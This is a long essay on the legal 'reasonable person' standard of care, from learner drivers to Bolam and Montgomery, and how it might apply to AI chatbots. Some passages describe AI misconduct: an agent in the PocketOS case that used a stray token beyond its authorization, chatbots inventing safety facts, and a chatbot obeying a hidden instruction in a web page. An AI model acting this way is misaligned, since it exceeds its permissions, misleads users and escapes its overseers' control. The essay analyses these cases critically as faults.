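It's not obvious why the law makes allowances for children but not for learner drivers. Two possible reasons are that everyone was once a child and that adults can usually see when they are dealing with one, but similar reasons apply to learners, since every driver was once a learner and British learners display a red L on the car. One difference is that nobody has to drive. Another appears in *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), in which a Minnesota court held a twelve-year-old boy to the adult standard for driving a motorboat. The court reasoned that adults who see children playing can make allowances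 for them, but people on a lake can't tell who is steering an approaching boat.

### Mental illness

UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015) describes *Dunnage v Randall and Another*. During a severe paranoid episode, a man poured petrol over himself at his nephew's home and lit it. He died, and his nephew was burned trying to stop him. The nephew sued, and the uncle had insurance. A lower court rejected the claim because of the uncle's illness, but the Court of Appeal held him to the standard of a reasonable person without the illness.

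According to Clyde & Co's *Duty of Care* (2015), the judges would excuse a defendant only if a medical condition removed his responsibility entirely, not if it only partly explained his conduct. He would have to be like a sleepwalker, or a man holding a knife whose arm someone else grips and directs. LawTeacher's *Breach of Duty Lecture* notes that this rule casts doubt on *Mansfield v Weetabix*, in which the court excused a truck driver who crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed illness had gradually deprived his brain of sugar.

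The court said it was avoiding a false distinction between physical and mental conditions, yet judges do allow for blindness. The best explanation is again that a blind man can take care in other ways, whereas the uncle's delusions left him unable to take care at all. This explanation makes the result look harsh, because the people least able to be careful get the least allowance. The usual defense is that someone has to bear the loss and the nephew had done nothing wrong, which, as in the learner's case, is an argument about who should pay.

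### How people build the figure

Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026), in *How to make a reasonable person*, studied which of a defendant's traits laypeople carry over to the reasonable person. They wrote eleven short cases involving negligence, self-defense or provocation, with fifteen facts about each defendant: five demographic facts, five tastes or personality traits, and five actions. In one case, Nadia, a red-haired software engineer who collects vinyl records, shoots her violent husband while he is attacking her.

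In the first experiment, 150 US residents rated the facts from 1 to 7. One third rated how relevant each fact was to the outcome, one third how much control the defendant had over it, and one third how normal it was. Another 200 people took part in a second experiment, in four groups of fifty. The first group chose the facts that would also be true of a reasonable person in the same situation, and the second chose the facts that would not. The third group chose what they would change to prevent the outcome. The fourth rated from 0 to 100 whether a juror should picture, for example, "a reasonable woman" in Nadia's place.

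When people imagined the reasonable person, they kept 59 percent of the facts and changed only 6 percent, and 95 percent of the changes were to actions. Normality was the best predictor of what they kept. Each extra point of normality multiplied the odds of keeping a fact by about 3.7, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 79 percent. They mostly changed abnormal things that the defendant could control. People seem to start from the defendant and correct what she did wrong, instead of inventing a model citizen. Since many facts were neither kept nor changed, the researchers suspect that people imagine only as much of the person as they need.

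Participants agreed less about which traits the standard *should* include. A generic "reasonable person" scored 68 on average, versions with a demographic trait 55, and versions with a taste or personality trait 52. The lower averages reflect a split, with many answers close to 0 or 100. Jurors who hear the same instruction may therefore picture different people. The researchers wrote only a few cases and have not yet determined whether the split is mainly between traits or between participants.

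These results suggest that if people judging AI systems come to see invented citations as normal for a chatbot, they may assume the hypothetical figure would invent citations too, and stop objecting to the practice.

### Whose idea of normal

Mayo Moran, a Canadian law professor, has long argued that ideas of normal behavior bring prejudice into the standard. Western Law's *Mayo Moran lectures on Tort Law's "Reasonable Person"* reports one of her examples, a 1966 Australian case in which a twelve-year-old boy threw a sharpened metal rod toward a girl and permanently blinded her in one eye. The majority of the High Court excused him because he had behaved as a normal boy of his age would, which Moran sums up as "boys will be boys". In a passage Gardner quotes, she says courts often forgive boys for giving in to the temptation to play somewhere dangerous, but rarely seem to consider that a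 girl might be tempted too.

The hypothetical person can also come to resemble the judge. Gardner quotes Elizabeth Handsley, who fears that changing "reasonable man" to "reasonable person" merely hides the male standard, since a male judge will probably still picture a man.

Gardner accepts these examples but thinks the fault lies with the people who use the reasonable person, because the figure has no standards of his own and takes on theirs, including their prejudices. His view implies that renaming the figure won't help while the same people apply it. Scottish Legal News' *Reasoning on the 'reasonable person'* quotes a warning from Valentin Jeutner, who wrote a history of the figure, that "the reasonable person is not you". Jeutner thinks the figure's main value is that it makes judges take someone else's perspective.

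Moran also wants to keep the reasonable person. In *The Reasonable Person* (2010), she argues that judges adopted the figure in constitutional and administrative law partly to correct the limits of their own point of view. In her earlier book, *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), she calls an objective standard essential but wants to rebuild it so that conduct is unreasonable if it shows indifference to other people's important interests, whether or not it is normal. She also asks why courts consider a defendant's age but not intelligence, when someone with an intellectual disability may have been unable to avoid the harm.

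Sewell (2022), in *From the Standpoint of The Reasonable Person*, sympathizes with Moran's test but points out that it is hard to tell when indifference lies behind an act. It would be harder still with an AI system. An evaluator could look only for outward signs, such as whether the system took any step to protect the person at risk. (Language models also learn more from some groups' writing than from others', so they may have a skewed idea of what is normal.)

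### What the person could have foreseen

The reasonable person knows what a careful person would have known or found out at the time. She knows common facts, such as that gasoline burns, and any relevant facts the defendant actually knew. She also knows the results of any checks a careful person would have made, so in the PocketOS case she would know what was on the volume.

The reasonable person isn't expected to know what people discover only later. In 1947, two patients at an English hospital became paralyzed after injections of anesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody knew in 1947 that this could happen. When the case reached the Court of Appeal, Denning said that the judges "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

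Ordinary people find this difficult. In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, Kneer (2022) described a man who buys cargo ships and chooses the second-cheapest of four inspection plans, which has their safety systems checked every six months. Some participants read that fifteen months passed without trouble. Others read that a safety system failed, and a ship hit a rock and spilled forty tons of oil. Both groups rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that choosing the plan was reasonable.

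In a second experiment, new participants rated the plan before learning the outcome and again afterwards. A third experiment was about a doctor who prescribes a drug with a 3 percent risk of liver damage. Kneer counted only participants who still put the risk at 3 percent after learning what happened. The three experiments had 151, 148 and 125 participants.

| Case | Outcome | Rating before | Rating after |
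|---|---|---|---|
| Ship owner, rated once | Good | Not asked | 5.24 |
| | Bad | Not asked | 3.96 |
| Ship owner, rated twice | Good | 5.12 | 5.40 |
| | Bad | 5.43 | 4.09 |
| Doctor, rated twice | Good | 5.45 | 5.98 |
| | Bad | 5.48 | 4.51 |

Psychologists usually explain such shifts as hindsight bias, in which people think an event was more likely once they know it happened. Kneer disagrees, because ratings of the doctor changed even among people who estimated the risk correctly. He also argues that if people were trying and failing to ignore the outcome, those who had rated the decision before learning the outcome would have kept their rating. They changed it instead, and having answered beforehand made no detectable difference to how they later rated the ship owner. He concludes that the ordinary concept of reasonableness includes the outcome, and that the law wrongly assumes jurors use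 the legal concept. If jurors apply the ordinary concept, negligence can become something close to strict liability.

This is good evidence that hindsight bias does not fully explain the results, but people can change their minds openly and still be mistaken. No participant saw both outcomes. It would be a stricter test to show the same people a lucky doctor and an unlucky one, who prescribed the same drug for the same reasons, and ask whether one was less reasonable. In the doctor's case, the bad outcome also included the drug failing to cure the patient, and Kneer gave no figure for how often it works, so participants may have lowered their opinion of the drug without changing their estimate of the risk to the liver. The ratings after a bad outcome were close to the middle of the scale or above it, so on average people became less sure that the decision was reasonable but did not firmly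 condemn it.

An evaluator of AI conduct should not inherit people's tendency to let a known outcome affect their judgment of a choice, whether or not that tendency is a bias. Suppose that an AI system makes the doctor's choice many times, and that 97 percent of cases end well. Using Kneer's figures, people who know the outcome would give an average rating of 0.97 × 5.98 + 0.03 × 4.51 = 5.94, whereas people who don't know it would give about 5.5. Knowing the outcome raises ratings when a case ends well and lowers them when it ends badly, and most cases end well when the risk is small. A system trained on such ratings would learn that gambles with good odds please people. This is easy to prevent, because raters can read the record up to the moment of decision and give their verdict before they learn what happened.

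### Choosing traits for an AI comparator

An AI system has traits that no human defendant has, and whoever designs its comparator must decide which of those traits the comparator should share. Suppose a woman asks a kitchen shop's chatbot for a good frying pan, and it recommends a non-stick one. She overheats the pan, and the fumes kill her parrot. She had mentioned the parrot in one of two hundred earlier messages to the shop, all of which the chatbot could have opened. If asked, the model behind the chatbot can also explain that fumes from an overheated non-stick pan can kill birds.

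The hypothetical person is a careful shop clerk. Suppose ordinary clerks don't know about the fumes and have no time to read two hundred messages. The verdict on the chatbot then depends on whether we give the hypothetical clerk the chatbot's speed and breadth of knowledge.

| What the clerk gets | What she would have done | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Recommended the pan | Reasonable |
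| Its speed | Read about the parrot but seen no danger | Reasonable |
| Its knowledge | Known about the fumes but not about the parrot | Reasonable |
| Both | Recommended a different pan | Careless |

In the third row, the clerk doesn't ask about birds because few customers keep them, and mentioning every unlikely danger would make the important warnings easy to miss.

The rule on special skill favors giving the hypothetical person both the AI's knowledge and its speed. Nobody would excuse a human clerk who had read about the parrot, knew about the fumes and kept quiet. Speed also removes most excuses based on lack of time. PocketOS's agent could not plead an emergency, since nobody was hurrying it.

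A clerk who has read nearly everything could connect almost any purchase with some possible accident, which would bring the standard close to hindsight. A sensible limit is to give her the system's knowledge but require her to use it only where a careful person would have had a reason to think of it, such as the customer mentioning a parrot in their messages.

Chatbots also often see very little of the situation. Suppose the shop shows the chatbot only the woman's latest message, which asks whether the pan will be all right with Charlie around, and the chatbot says yes. A clerk who had served her for years would know that Charlie is the parrot, and compared with that clerk the chatbot was careless. A clerk who saw only the one message could not have known, but a careful person who knows that she can't see much makes up for it, as the blind man does with his cane. She would have asked who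 Charlie was. The chatbot is therefore careless compared with this clerk too, because it didn't ask. Its answer would be reasonable only if the hypothetical clerk were also unaware of how little she can see, and courts refuse to give the hypothetical person that sort of trait.

Suppose the chatbot also says that the manufacturer tested the pan around pet birds, when there was no such test. Language models sometimes fabricate details like this. If the clerk shares that tendency, she might have invented a test too, and the chatbot's answer would count as reasonable. This repeats Menlove's excuse from 1837 and produces what Gardner calls an unreasonable reasonable person. A clerk without the tendency would not have mentioned a test she had never heard of, so the chatbot was careless.

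A chatbot's tendency to make things up excuses nothing, and anyone who knows about it has to take more precautions. A driver who knows he has seizures can't use one as an excuse, because he should not have been driving. Likewise, a shop that knows its chatbot makes things up has to check the chatbot's safety claims or keep it away from safety questions. If the chatbot can look up the manual, the comparator should look it up.

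Developers may have a stronger argument under the exception for a person whose arm someone else directs. If an attacker takes full control of a chatbot's account and types the messages himself, there is no conduct by the chatbot to judge. But a chatbot that follows a false instruction hidden in a web page is more like a gullible clerk, and courts don't excuse people for being gullible.

Calling a system experimental does not help much either. Mrs Weston was plainly a learner, and her instructor knew it. Denning held that a person gives up the right to sue only by agreeing to waive the claim, not by knowing about a risk or even being willing to take it. By that reasoning, a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes does not lower the standard for what it tells a customer.

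A shop clerk is a natural comparison for a chatbot that sells pans. When people ask the same model about a lease or a lump they have found, the natural comparison is a lawyer or a doctor, and those professions have their own views about what their members should know.

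## Setting the bar for expert work

Courts compare surgeons with competent surgeons and lawyers with competent lawyers, because an ordinary careful person wouldn't know how to do their work. This raises the bar, but it also makes the standard harder for judges and jurors to apply. The jurors in Menlove's case knew roughly how a prudent farmer looks after hay. A judge or juror usually doesn't know how a competent psychiatrist gives electroconvulsive therapy, and has to learn it from other psychiatrists. Courts then have to decide how far to trust them.

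### A responsible body of opinion

John Bolam had suffered from depression for more than a decade when he admitted himself to a London psychiatric hospital in 1954, according to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021). A doctor there treated him with electroconvulsive therapy, which sends a current through the brain to cause a fit. The doctor did not give him muscle relaxants or restrain him, and the fit fractured both his hips. Some doctors routinely gave relaxants, but others thought the drugs were dangerous, and many believed that restraints could make fractures more likely.

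At the Bolam trial in 1957, Mr Justice McNair told the jury not to use the man on the Clapham omnibus as the standard, "because he has not got this special skill". MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* reports that he told them to use the standard of the "ordinary skilled man", and added that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* explains to surveyors that English courts now apply the Bolam test to professional negligence in general.

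McNair's direction demands more of doctors than of other people, because it compares them with skilled doctors. But it also clears them of negligence whenever a responsible group of colleagues does the same thing. Other trades lack this protection, since courts can find even a universal trade practice negligent.

The protection is strongest when experts disagree. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, two consultants thought a patient probably had tuberculosis but operated to rule out cancer before her test results came back. The operation damaged a nerve to her vocal cords. The trial judge preferred the expert who called the operation a mistake. The House of Lords held that this preference was not enough to prove negligence, because an equally competent body of opinion supported the decision. That body of opinion need not be large. In a 1995 case about spinal surgery, the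 Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about eleven specialists in fields with more than a thousand surgeons.

This makes sense if a judge has no medical grounds for choosing between two schools of thought. It's less convincing if one school has never considered the risk, a possibility the House of Lords dealt with in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup and had trouble breathing. The doctor on call did not come. Patrick's breathing then failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. A tube in his airway would have saved him, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether it would have been negligent for her to come and not insert the tube.

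Experts disagreed about that too. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a court need not accept a professional opinion that fails to "withstand logical analysis", though he expected such cases to be rare, according to PolyU's summary. The court must be satisfied that the experts weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Patrick's family still lost, because inserting a tube has its own dangers and the defense experts had reasons for waiting.

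After Bolitho, a judge can reject a bad professional standard but will not set a better one. This modest power suits a fact-finder who can follow an argument without being able to practice medicine.

### What the patient is entitled to know

Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to make babies large. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, knew there was a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. McLellan did not mention it, because she believed that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen gravely injured the baby. The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and found for the hospital.

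The UK Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, separated two questions that those courts had treated as one. They held that the likelihood of the baby's shoulders getting stuck is a medical question, but whether to tell the mother is not, because she may have her own reasons for running or avoiding the risk. The judges wrote that if Bolam governed disclosure, courts would end up approving differences in practice that reflect only doctors' attitudes to "the degree of respect owed to their patients".

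A doctor must now take reasonable care to tell the patient about any material risk of the treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second test comes from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. An operation carried a small risk of blinding the other, and that risk mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

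This hypothetical patient receives advice, like the reasonable consumer in advertising law, so the judges didn't ask how she would have delivered the baby. Because she shares the actual patient's circumstances, they refused to reduce materiality to a percentage. They cited a case about a mother with chickenpox whose baby faced about a 1 percent risk of brain damage. A doctor might consider that risk insubstantial, while the mother might consider it grave enough to want to decide for herself.

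The judges allowed a few exceptions, such as emergencies and patients who say they would rather not know. They also warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely asking for a signature on a form. They conceded that the new rule would make lawsuits harder to predict, but accepted this so that patients could choose.

Eight years later, the UK Supreme Court limited that choice in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man admitted with chest pains, because he was no longer in pain and had no clear diagnosis. He died the day after he left the hospital. His family argued that the court should decide which alternatives were reasonable, just as it decides which risks are material. The court disagreed and applied the Bolam test. If ten treatments are possible and a responsible doctor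 narrows them to four, she has to discuss only those four, even if other responsible doctors favor the remaining six.

The judges thought that a longer list would confuse patients and force doctors to describe treatments they considered wrong. But the family's lawyers had a point that a judgment about "clinical suitability" can contain a value judgment. Dr McLellan, for example, could have said that she did not consider a caesarean suitable. The boundary between medical questions and questions for the patient is therefore less firm than it appears in Montgomery, because the professional still decides which options the patient can choose from.

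### American custom and a cheap eye test

American courts traditionally went further than Bolam and let medical custom define the standard of care. A plaintiff normally had to call a doctor to testify that the defendant had departed from accepted practice.

The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1974. Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists for years about her contact lenses. When one of them measured the pressure in her eyes, she was 32 and had lost most of her side vision to glaucoma. Experts for both sides agreed that specialists did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Because the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, the court held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury.

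The judges did not work out whether the test was inexpensive enough to justify giving it to people under 40. Finding one case in that group would take 25,000 tests, which at $5 each would cost $125,000. That could well be worth paying to save someone's sight. But if 2 percent of healthy people have a high reading, those tests would also produce about 500 false alarms, each needing further visits and perhaps drops that the patient didn't need. At $200 each, the false alarms would add $100,000. The test would also miss some real cases, and treatment would not save every eye. The profession's age limit may have been a sensible response to these facts, even if it looked lazy to an outsider, or it may have been merely a habit. The court could not tell which without doing the calculation.

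Few other courts followed *Helling*. Washington's legislature passed a law in 1975 tying the standard to the skill and care "possessed" by others in the profession. Four years later the state's supreme court decided that the law had not overturned *Helling*, since doctors can possess more skill than they use.

The wider law has since moved some way toward the court's position. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose "restatements" of the law guide American judges without binding them, approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. It defines reasonable care as the care that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Custom remains important evidence of competence, but a plaintiff may argue that a common practice is incompetent, for instance because good research has discredited it. The profession still sets the standard, but through its considered opinion instead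 of its habits. People judge in a similar way when they condemn shortcuts they take themselves.

### Which professional a chatbot has to match

Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump might have gone to a family doctor, a dermatologist or a cancer surgeon, who would each respond differently. This raises the question of which doctor's standard the chatbot should meet. For hospital doctors, English law sets the standard by the post they hold. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor on a ward for premature babies put a tube into a vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings wrong. The Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard because he was inexperienced, but it cleared him because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work. It found the senior colleague negligent for missing the mistake.

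For a chatbot, the equivalent of a doctor's post is the task it takes on. If it tells the user to show the lump to a doctor this week, it has acted as a careful family doctor would when referring a patient. If it says the lump is harmless, it has done a specialist's work and has to meet the specialist's standard. An advantage of this rule is that a system can choose the lower standard by referring the question, as the junior doctor did. But a referral has to ask someone to check the work, and a chatbot does not do that by ending every answer with advice to consult a professional.

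A new kind of adviser may have its own methods, but it can't ignore what the established profession knows about the harm they do. This would apply to a chatbot even if its developer argued that it belonged to no profession. An English court heard a similar argument in *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), after a patient died from a rare reaction to a Chinese herbal remedy. The judge agreed that it would be unfair to treat the herbalist as an orthodox doctor, but he also refused to judge him only by other herbalists. He held that someone who offers an alternative to orthodox medicine has to find out whether the orthodox journals have reported that a remedy is dangerous. The herbalist won because the reports would not have deterred a careful practitioner from prescribing the remedy.

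The Bolam test works less well for a chatbot than for a doctor when experts disagree. Suppose nine doctors in ten recommend treatment A and one in ten recommends B, each for responsible reasons. A doctor who recommends B is not negligent, and about a tenth of patients get B. If most patients start asking one chatbot and it always recommends B, each answer passes the Bolam test, but a minority practice has become the usual treatment without any doctor changing their mind. If B later turns out to be worse, the harm is many times larger than if only a tenth of patients had received it. A chatbot that recommends A or B depending on how the patient words the question would also pass every time.

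An evaluator could address this by requiring the chatbot to say that doctors disagree. The cardiologist in McCulloch did not have to do that, but the reasons for excusing her are weaker here. A chatbot won't carry out the treatment, so it isn't being asked to act against its own judgment, and it has no other patients waiting. Too much information could still confuse people, which is a reason to describe the main disagreement and leave out treatments that hardly anyone uses.

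Montgomery adds a second hypothetical person to the evaluator, a reasonable person in the position of whoever receives the advice. Suppose a tenant asks whether to sign a lease that lets the landlord end it with two months' notice. A competent lawyer would know whether the clause is valid, but legal skill can't determine how much the risk of moving matters to the tenant, which depends on whether she has children at a local school. An evaluator made up entirely of lawyers might approve of an answer that said only that the clause was standard. A reasonable tenant would also want to know that she could lose her home in two months. If she had mentioned the school earlier in the conversation, the second part of the Montgomery test would also require the chatbot to connect the notice period to her children's schooling.

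### New York's bill on chatbots and licensed professions

New York legislators have tried to regulate this kind of advice by borrowing from licensing law. The original text of Senate bill S7263, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have barred a company from letting its chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. It covered law, medicine and many other licensed professions. Anyone harmed could have sued for damages, and a notice that the chatbot was not human would not have been a defense.

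Like Rhode Island's bills, S7263 compared the system with an imagined human, but with one who has no license rather than one who takes proper care. An unlicensed person breaks the law by practicing medicine even if her diagnosis is right, so the quality of a chatbot's answer had no bearing on whether the company had broken the rule, only on whether a user had suffered any damage to sue for. A test of this kind can keep machines out of a profession, but it doesn't give developers a standard for how good the advice has to be.

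Critics mainly objected that it would be hard to know which answers the bill prohibited. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), law professor Oliver Roberts complained that the sponsors had defined neither "substantive" nor "permit" and had left courts to pretend that a machine was a human lawyer. The law firm Perkins Coie added in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* that existing cases on unlicensed practice may not fit conversations with AI. A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but it too expected uncertainty, because a single rule would cover both doctors and interior designers. It wanted legislators to start with the professions where mistakes do the most harm.

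The complaint about vagueness is stronger here than it was in Menlove's case, where his lawyer raised it and the judges rightly dismissed it. A farmer who isn't sure how much care is enough can always take more, but a company that isn't sure whether an answer counts as practicing law can't protect itself by answering more carefully. A more careful answer is more like a lawyer's, so the company can only refuse. Roberts expected those refusals to hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, which seems likely.

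The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* objected that the bill's earlier text would also cover a chatbot that openly said it was an AI and never claimed a qualification, and perhaps a doctor who used AI to draft her notes. The council asked for a ban limited to impersonation, and the sponsors largely agreed. The New York State Senate's revised *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), as amended on May 26, 2026, forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. Users could no longer sue, but the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. The companion bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has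 neither the word "knowingly" nor the exception for users who bypass safeguards.

The new wording answers most of the vagueness objection. A chatbot that invents a license number clearly breaks the rule, and one that explains a lease while calling itself an AI probably doesn't. Some cases are still unclear, such as a chatbot with a doctor's name and a white coat in its picture. But the sponsors gained this clarity by no longer regulating the advice itself, so a chatbot that truthfully calls itself an AI could tell someone to ignore a dangerous lump without breaking the amended rule.

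Neither version has become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records that the Senate sent the bill back to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and lists no vote by the full Senate. Both chambers adjourned for the year that day (Newsday, 2026). City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) does not include the bill among the AI measures that passed both chambers. The sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the session that starts in January 2027.

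### The exemplary professional in Claude's constitution

Anthropic already uses a professional comparator to guide its models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In it, the company suggests a heuristic called the exemplary professional test. Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from such a person. The test also applies to particular roles, so when Claude helps a journalist, it should check facts as an exemplary journalist would.

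This is a higher bar than the Bolam test sets. Bolam requires only the skill of an ordinary competent doctor, partly because it would be harsh to hold half a profession liable for being average. That concern doesn't apply when a developer sets a target for its own model. Anthropic's stated reason for the higher bar is that standards should not fall below those of conscientious human professionals as AI takes over more of their work.

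Much of the standard depends on the adjustments. Anthropic says that Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to, can't take a break to consult a colleague, and faces people who work hard to trick it. Copies of one model also make the same mistakes in many conversations at once. These are circumstances in the legal sense, like blindness, and most of them call for more caution. Another difference Anthropic lists is that Claude is better than human professionals at some things and worse at others. A court would count only the strengths, because extra skill raises the standard of care but inexperience doesn't lower it.

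The heuristic leaves open which profession's exemplar to use when a question belongs to several, and what to do when exemplary professionals disagree. A bigger difference from the law is that the model applies the test to itself. Its answer about what a good engineer would do depends on its own view of good engineering, which is the kind of test Menlove wanted. This is unavoidable when the heuristic is used as guidance, because anyone who tries to act well has to use their own judgment. But it would be circular for the model to evaluate its own conduct this way, so somebody else has to compare that conduct with the standard.

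The PocketOS deletion shows why that matters. Anthropic's examples of professional conduct include staying within what one is authorized to do and handling access responsibly. Using a stray token clearly violates these standards, but the agent, which ran on a Claude model, used one anyway.

### When the system outperforms the profession

Holding AI to the standard of a competent professional assumes that professionals know best, an assumption that is weakening in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) reports a test of a Microsoft system on difficult published cases, in which it had to ask for each finding and order each test. The system reached the right diagnosis in about 80 percent of the cases, compared with an average of 20 percent for 21 experienced doctors.

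That gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary practice. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and the cases were rare and puzzling, with no healthy patients among them. A competent doctor would refer such a case to a specialist. Anyone who uses tests like this one to set the bar should give the human experts their normal tools, or the bar will be too low.

Even a fair test could excuse some avoidable errors. Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly and competent doctors diagnose 60, but the system's 20 failures include 3 that almost any doctor would have got right. Judged case by case, the system was careless in those 3, regardless of its total. In the other 17 it did no worse than a competent doctor, so the Bolam test would clear it, even if it had the information it needed and failed to use it. The rule on special skill fixes this by comparing the system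 with an imagined doctor who has the system's own knowledge.

The evidence is less favorable when patients ask the questions. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people using a search engine or any other method they chose. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well get more information from users. But a competent doctor asks about what the patient hasn't mentioned, so an evaluator that checks only whether an answer fits the question will miss much of what makes a consultation good.

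Better machines also create pressure to raise the standard for human experts. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), radiologists who used AI to read breast scans found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Their reading workload fell by 44 percent, and false alarms barely increased. The AI-supported readings found about one more cancer for every 700 women. By comparison, the Washington court found eye specialists negligent for omitting a test that would have found one case in 25,000.

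A clinic that reads scans without AI is still not negligent under Bolam, as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same. The argument for requiring AI is stronger than the argument for the precaution in *Helling*, because AI seems to save work. The argument isn't conclusive, since some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, and results from a Swedish program with expert readers may not apply to other clinics. As such results accumulate, though, a court could use Bolitho's reasoning to ask whether the clinic has any defensible reason for refusing to use AI.

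If doctors adopt AI, their unaided practice may stop being a good benchmark for it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish specialists who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The study was not randomized, so something else may have changed over those months. If AI use caused the drop, a system compared with unaided doctors would face an easier test each year, even if it did not improve. If it were compared with doctors using AI, the standard would depend partly on the system itself.

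Expert witnesses would be in the same position, since their idea of competent practice would come partly from the systems they were judging. A profession can guard against this by recording specific expectations, such as how many growths a colonoscopist should find, before it comes to depend on those systems.

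## How courts give the standard content

Wisconsin's jury instruction on ordinary care would be worded the same in a case about a haystack, a taxi or a chatbot. Jurors must still decide whether a particular defendant did enough on a particular occasion. Courts give the standard content by dividing the work between judge and jury, and by letting both sides offer evidence of what careful people do.

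### Judge and jury

In an American trial, the judge states the standard and the jury decides whether the defendant met it. But if reasonable people could reach only one answer on the evidence, the judge gives that answer instead of the jury. In the Birmingham frost case, Baron Alderson wrote that there was "no evidence to be left to the jury". Rulings like his turn small pieces of the standard into law, because later judges have to follow them.

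Judges also shape the standard by choosing which instructions to give jurors. In a case that CALI reprints, a driver in Syracuse, New York, turned into the afternoon sun and killed a pedestrian, Irene Lifson. The trial judge told the jurors that they could treat the glare as a sudden emergency, and they cleared the driver. In 2011 New York's highest court held that the judge should not have given this instruction. The court had earlier ruled out the instruction for a driver who slid on ice after two hours of bad weather, but allowed it for one who braked when a child ran out between parked cars. These decisions don't define an emergency precisely, but a lawyer who knows them can guess how a judge would treat a new case, such as one involving fog.

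Jurors contribute everyday experience. Most people weigh small risks all day, and CALI thinks this is probably the main reason the law treats jurors as the right experts on carelessness. Jurors also judge particulars that no rule could list in advance, such as a certain bend in the road at a certain hour. Their experience suits some questions about AI better than others, because they know what it's like to ask for advice and get a bad answer, but few have trained a model.

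Jurors usually announce only who won and how much money is due, without giving reasons, and no later jury has to agree with them. Suppose 70 percent of juries would find a certain act negligent. If two victims of the same act sue separately, the chance that their juries disagree is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent. Few people notice this inconsistency with ordinary accidents, because each one is slightly different. But a chatbot can give thousands of people the same answer, and a developer that won one trial over it and lost the next wouldn't know whether to change the answer.

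A judge's finding about what reasonable care requires does not bind later courts, even when the judge gives reasons. English judges usually decide negligence cases without a jury and explain their decisions. In *Qualcast v Haynes* (1959), a foundry worker burned his foot with molten metal, and the trial judge thought earlier decisions obliged him to find the employer negligent for not urging the man to wear protective boots. The House of Lords held that they did not, because what reasonable care requires in a particular foundry is a question of fact. Lord Somervell warned that if such findings were treated as law, the system of precedent would "die from a surfeit of authorities".

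An evaluator of AI outputs could divide the work similarly, using written rules for the clear cases and a panel's judgment for the rest. Unlike a jury, the panel could record its reasons. But if the developer trained a system on every recorded verdict, the system might learn rules from details that mattered in only one case, which is roughly what the Lords were trying to prevent.

### Tugs without radios

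Custom is the most obvious evidence of what careful people do. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, so their masters didn't take shelter. The owner could point out that most tug companies did not supply radios.

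Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* fifteen years before his formula, held the owner liable anyway. By then a receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand accepted that customary precautions are usually reasonable, but he thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

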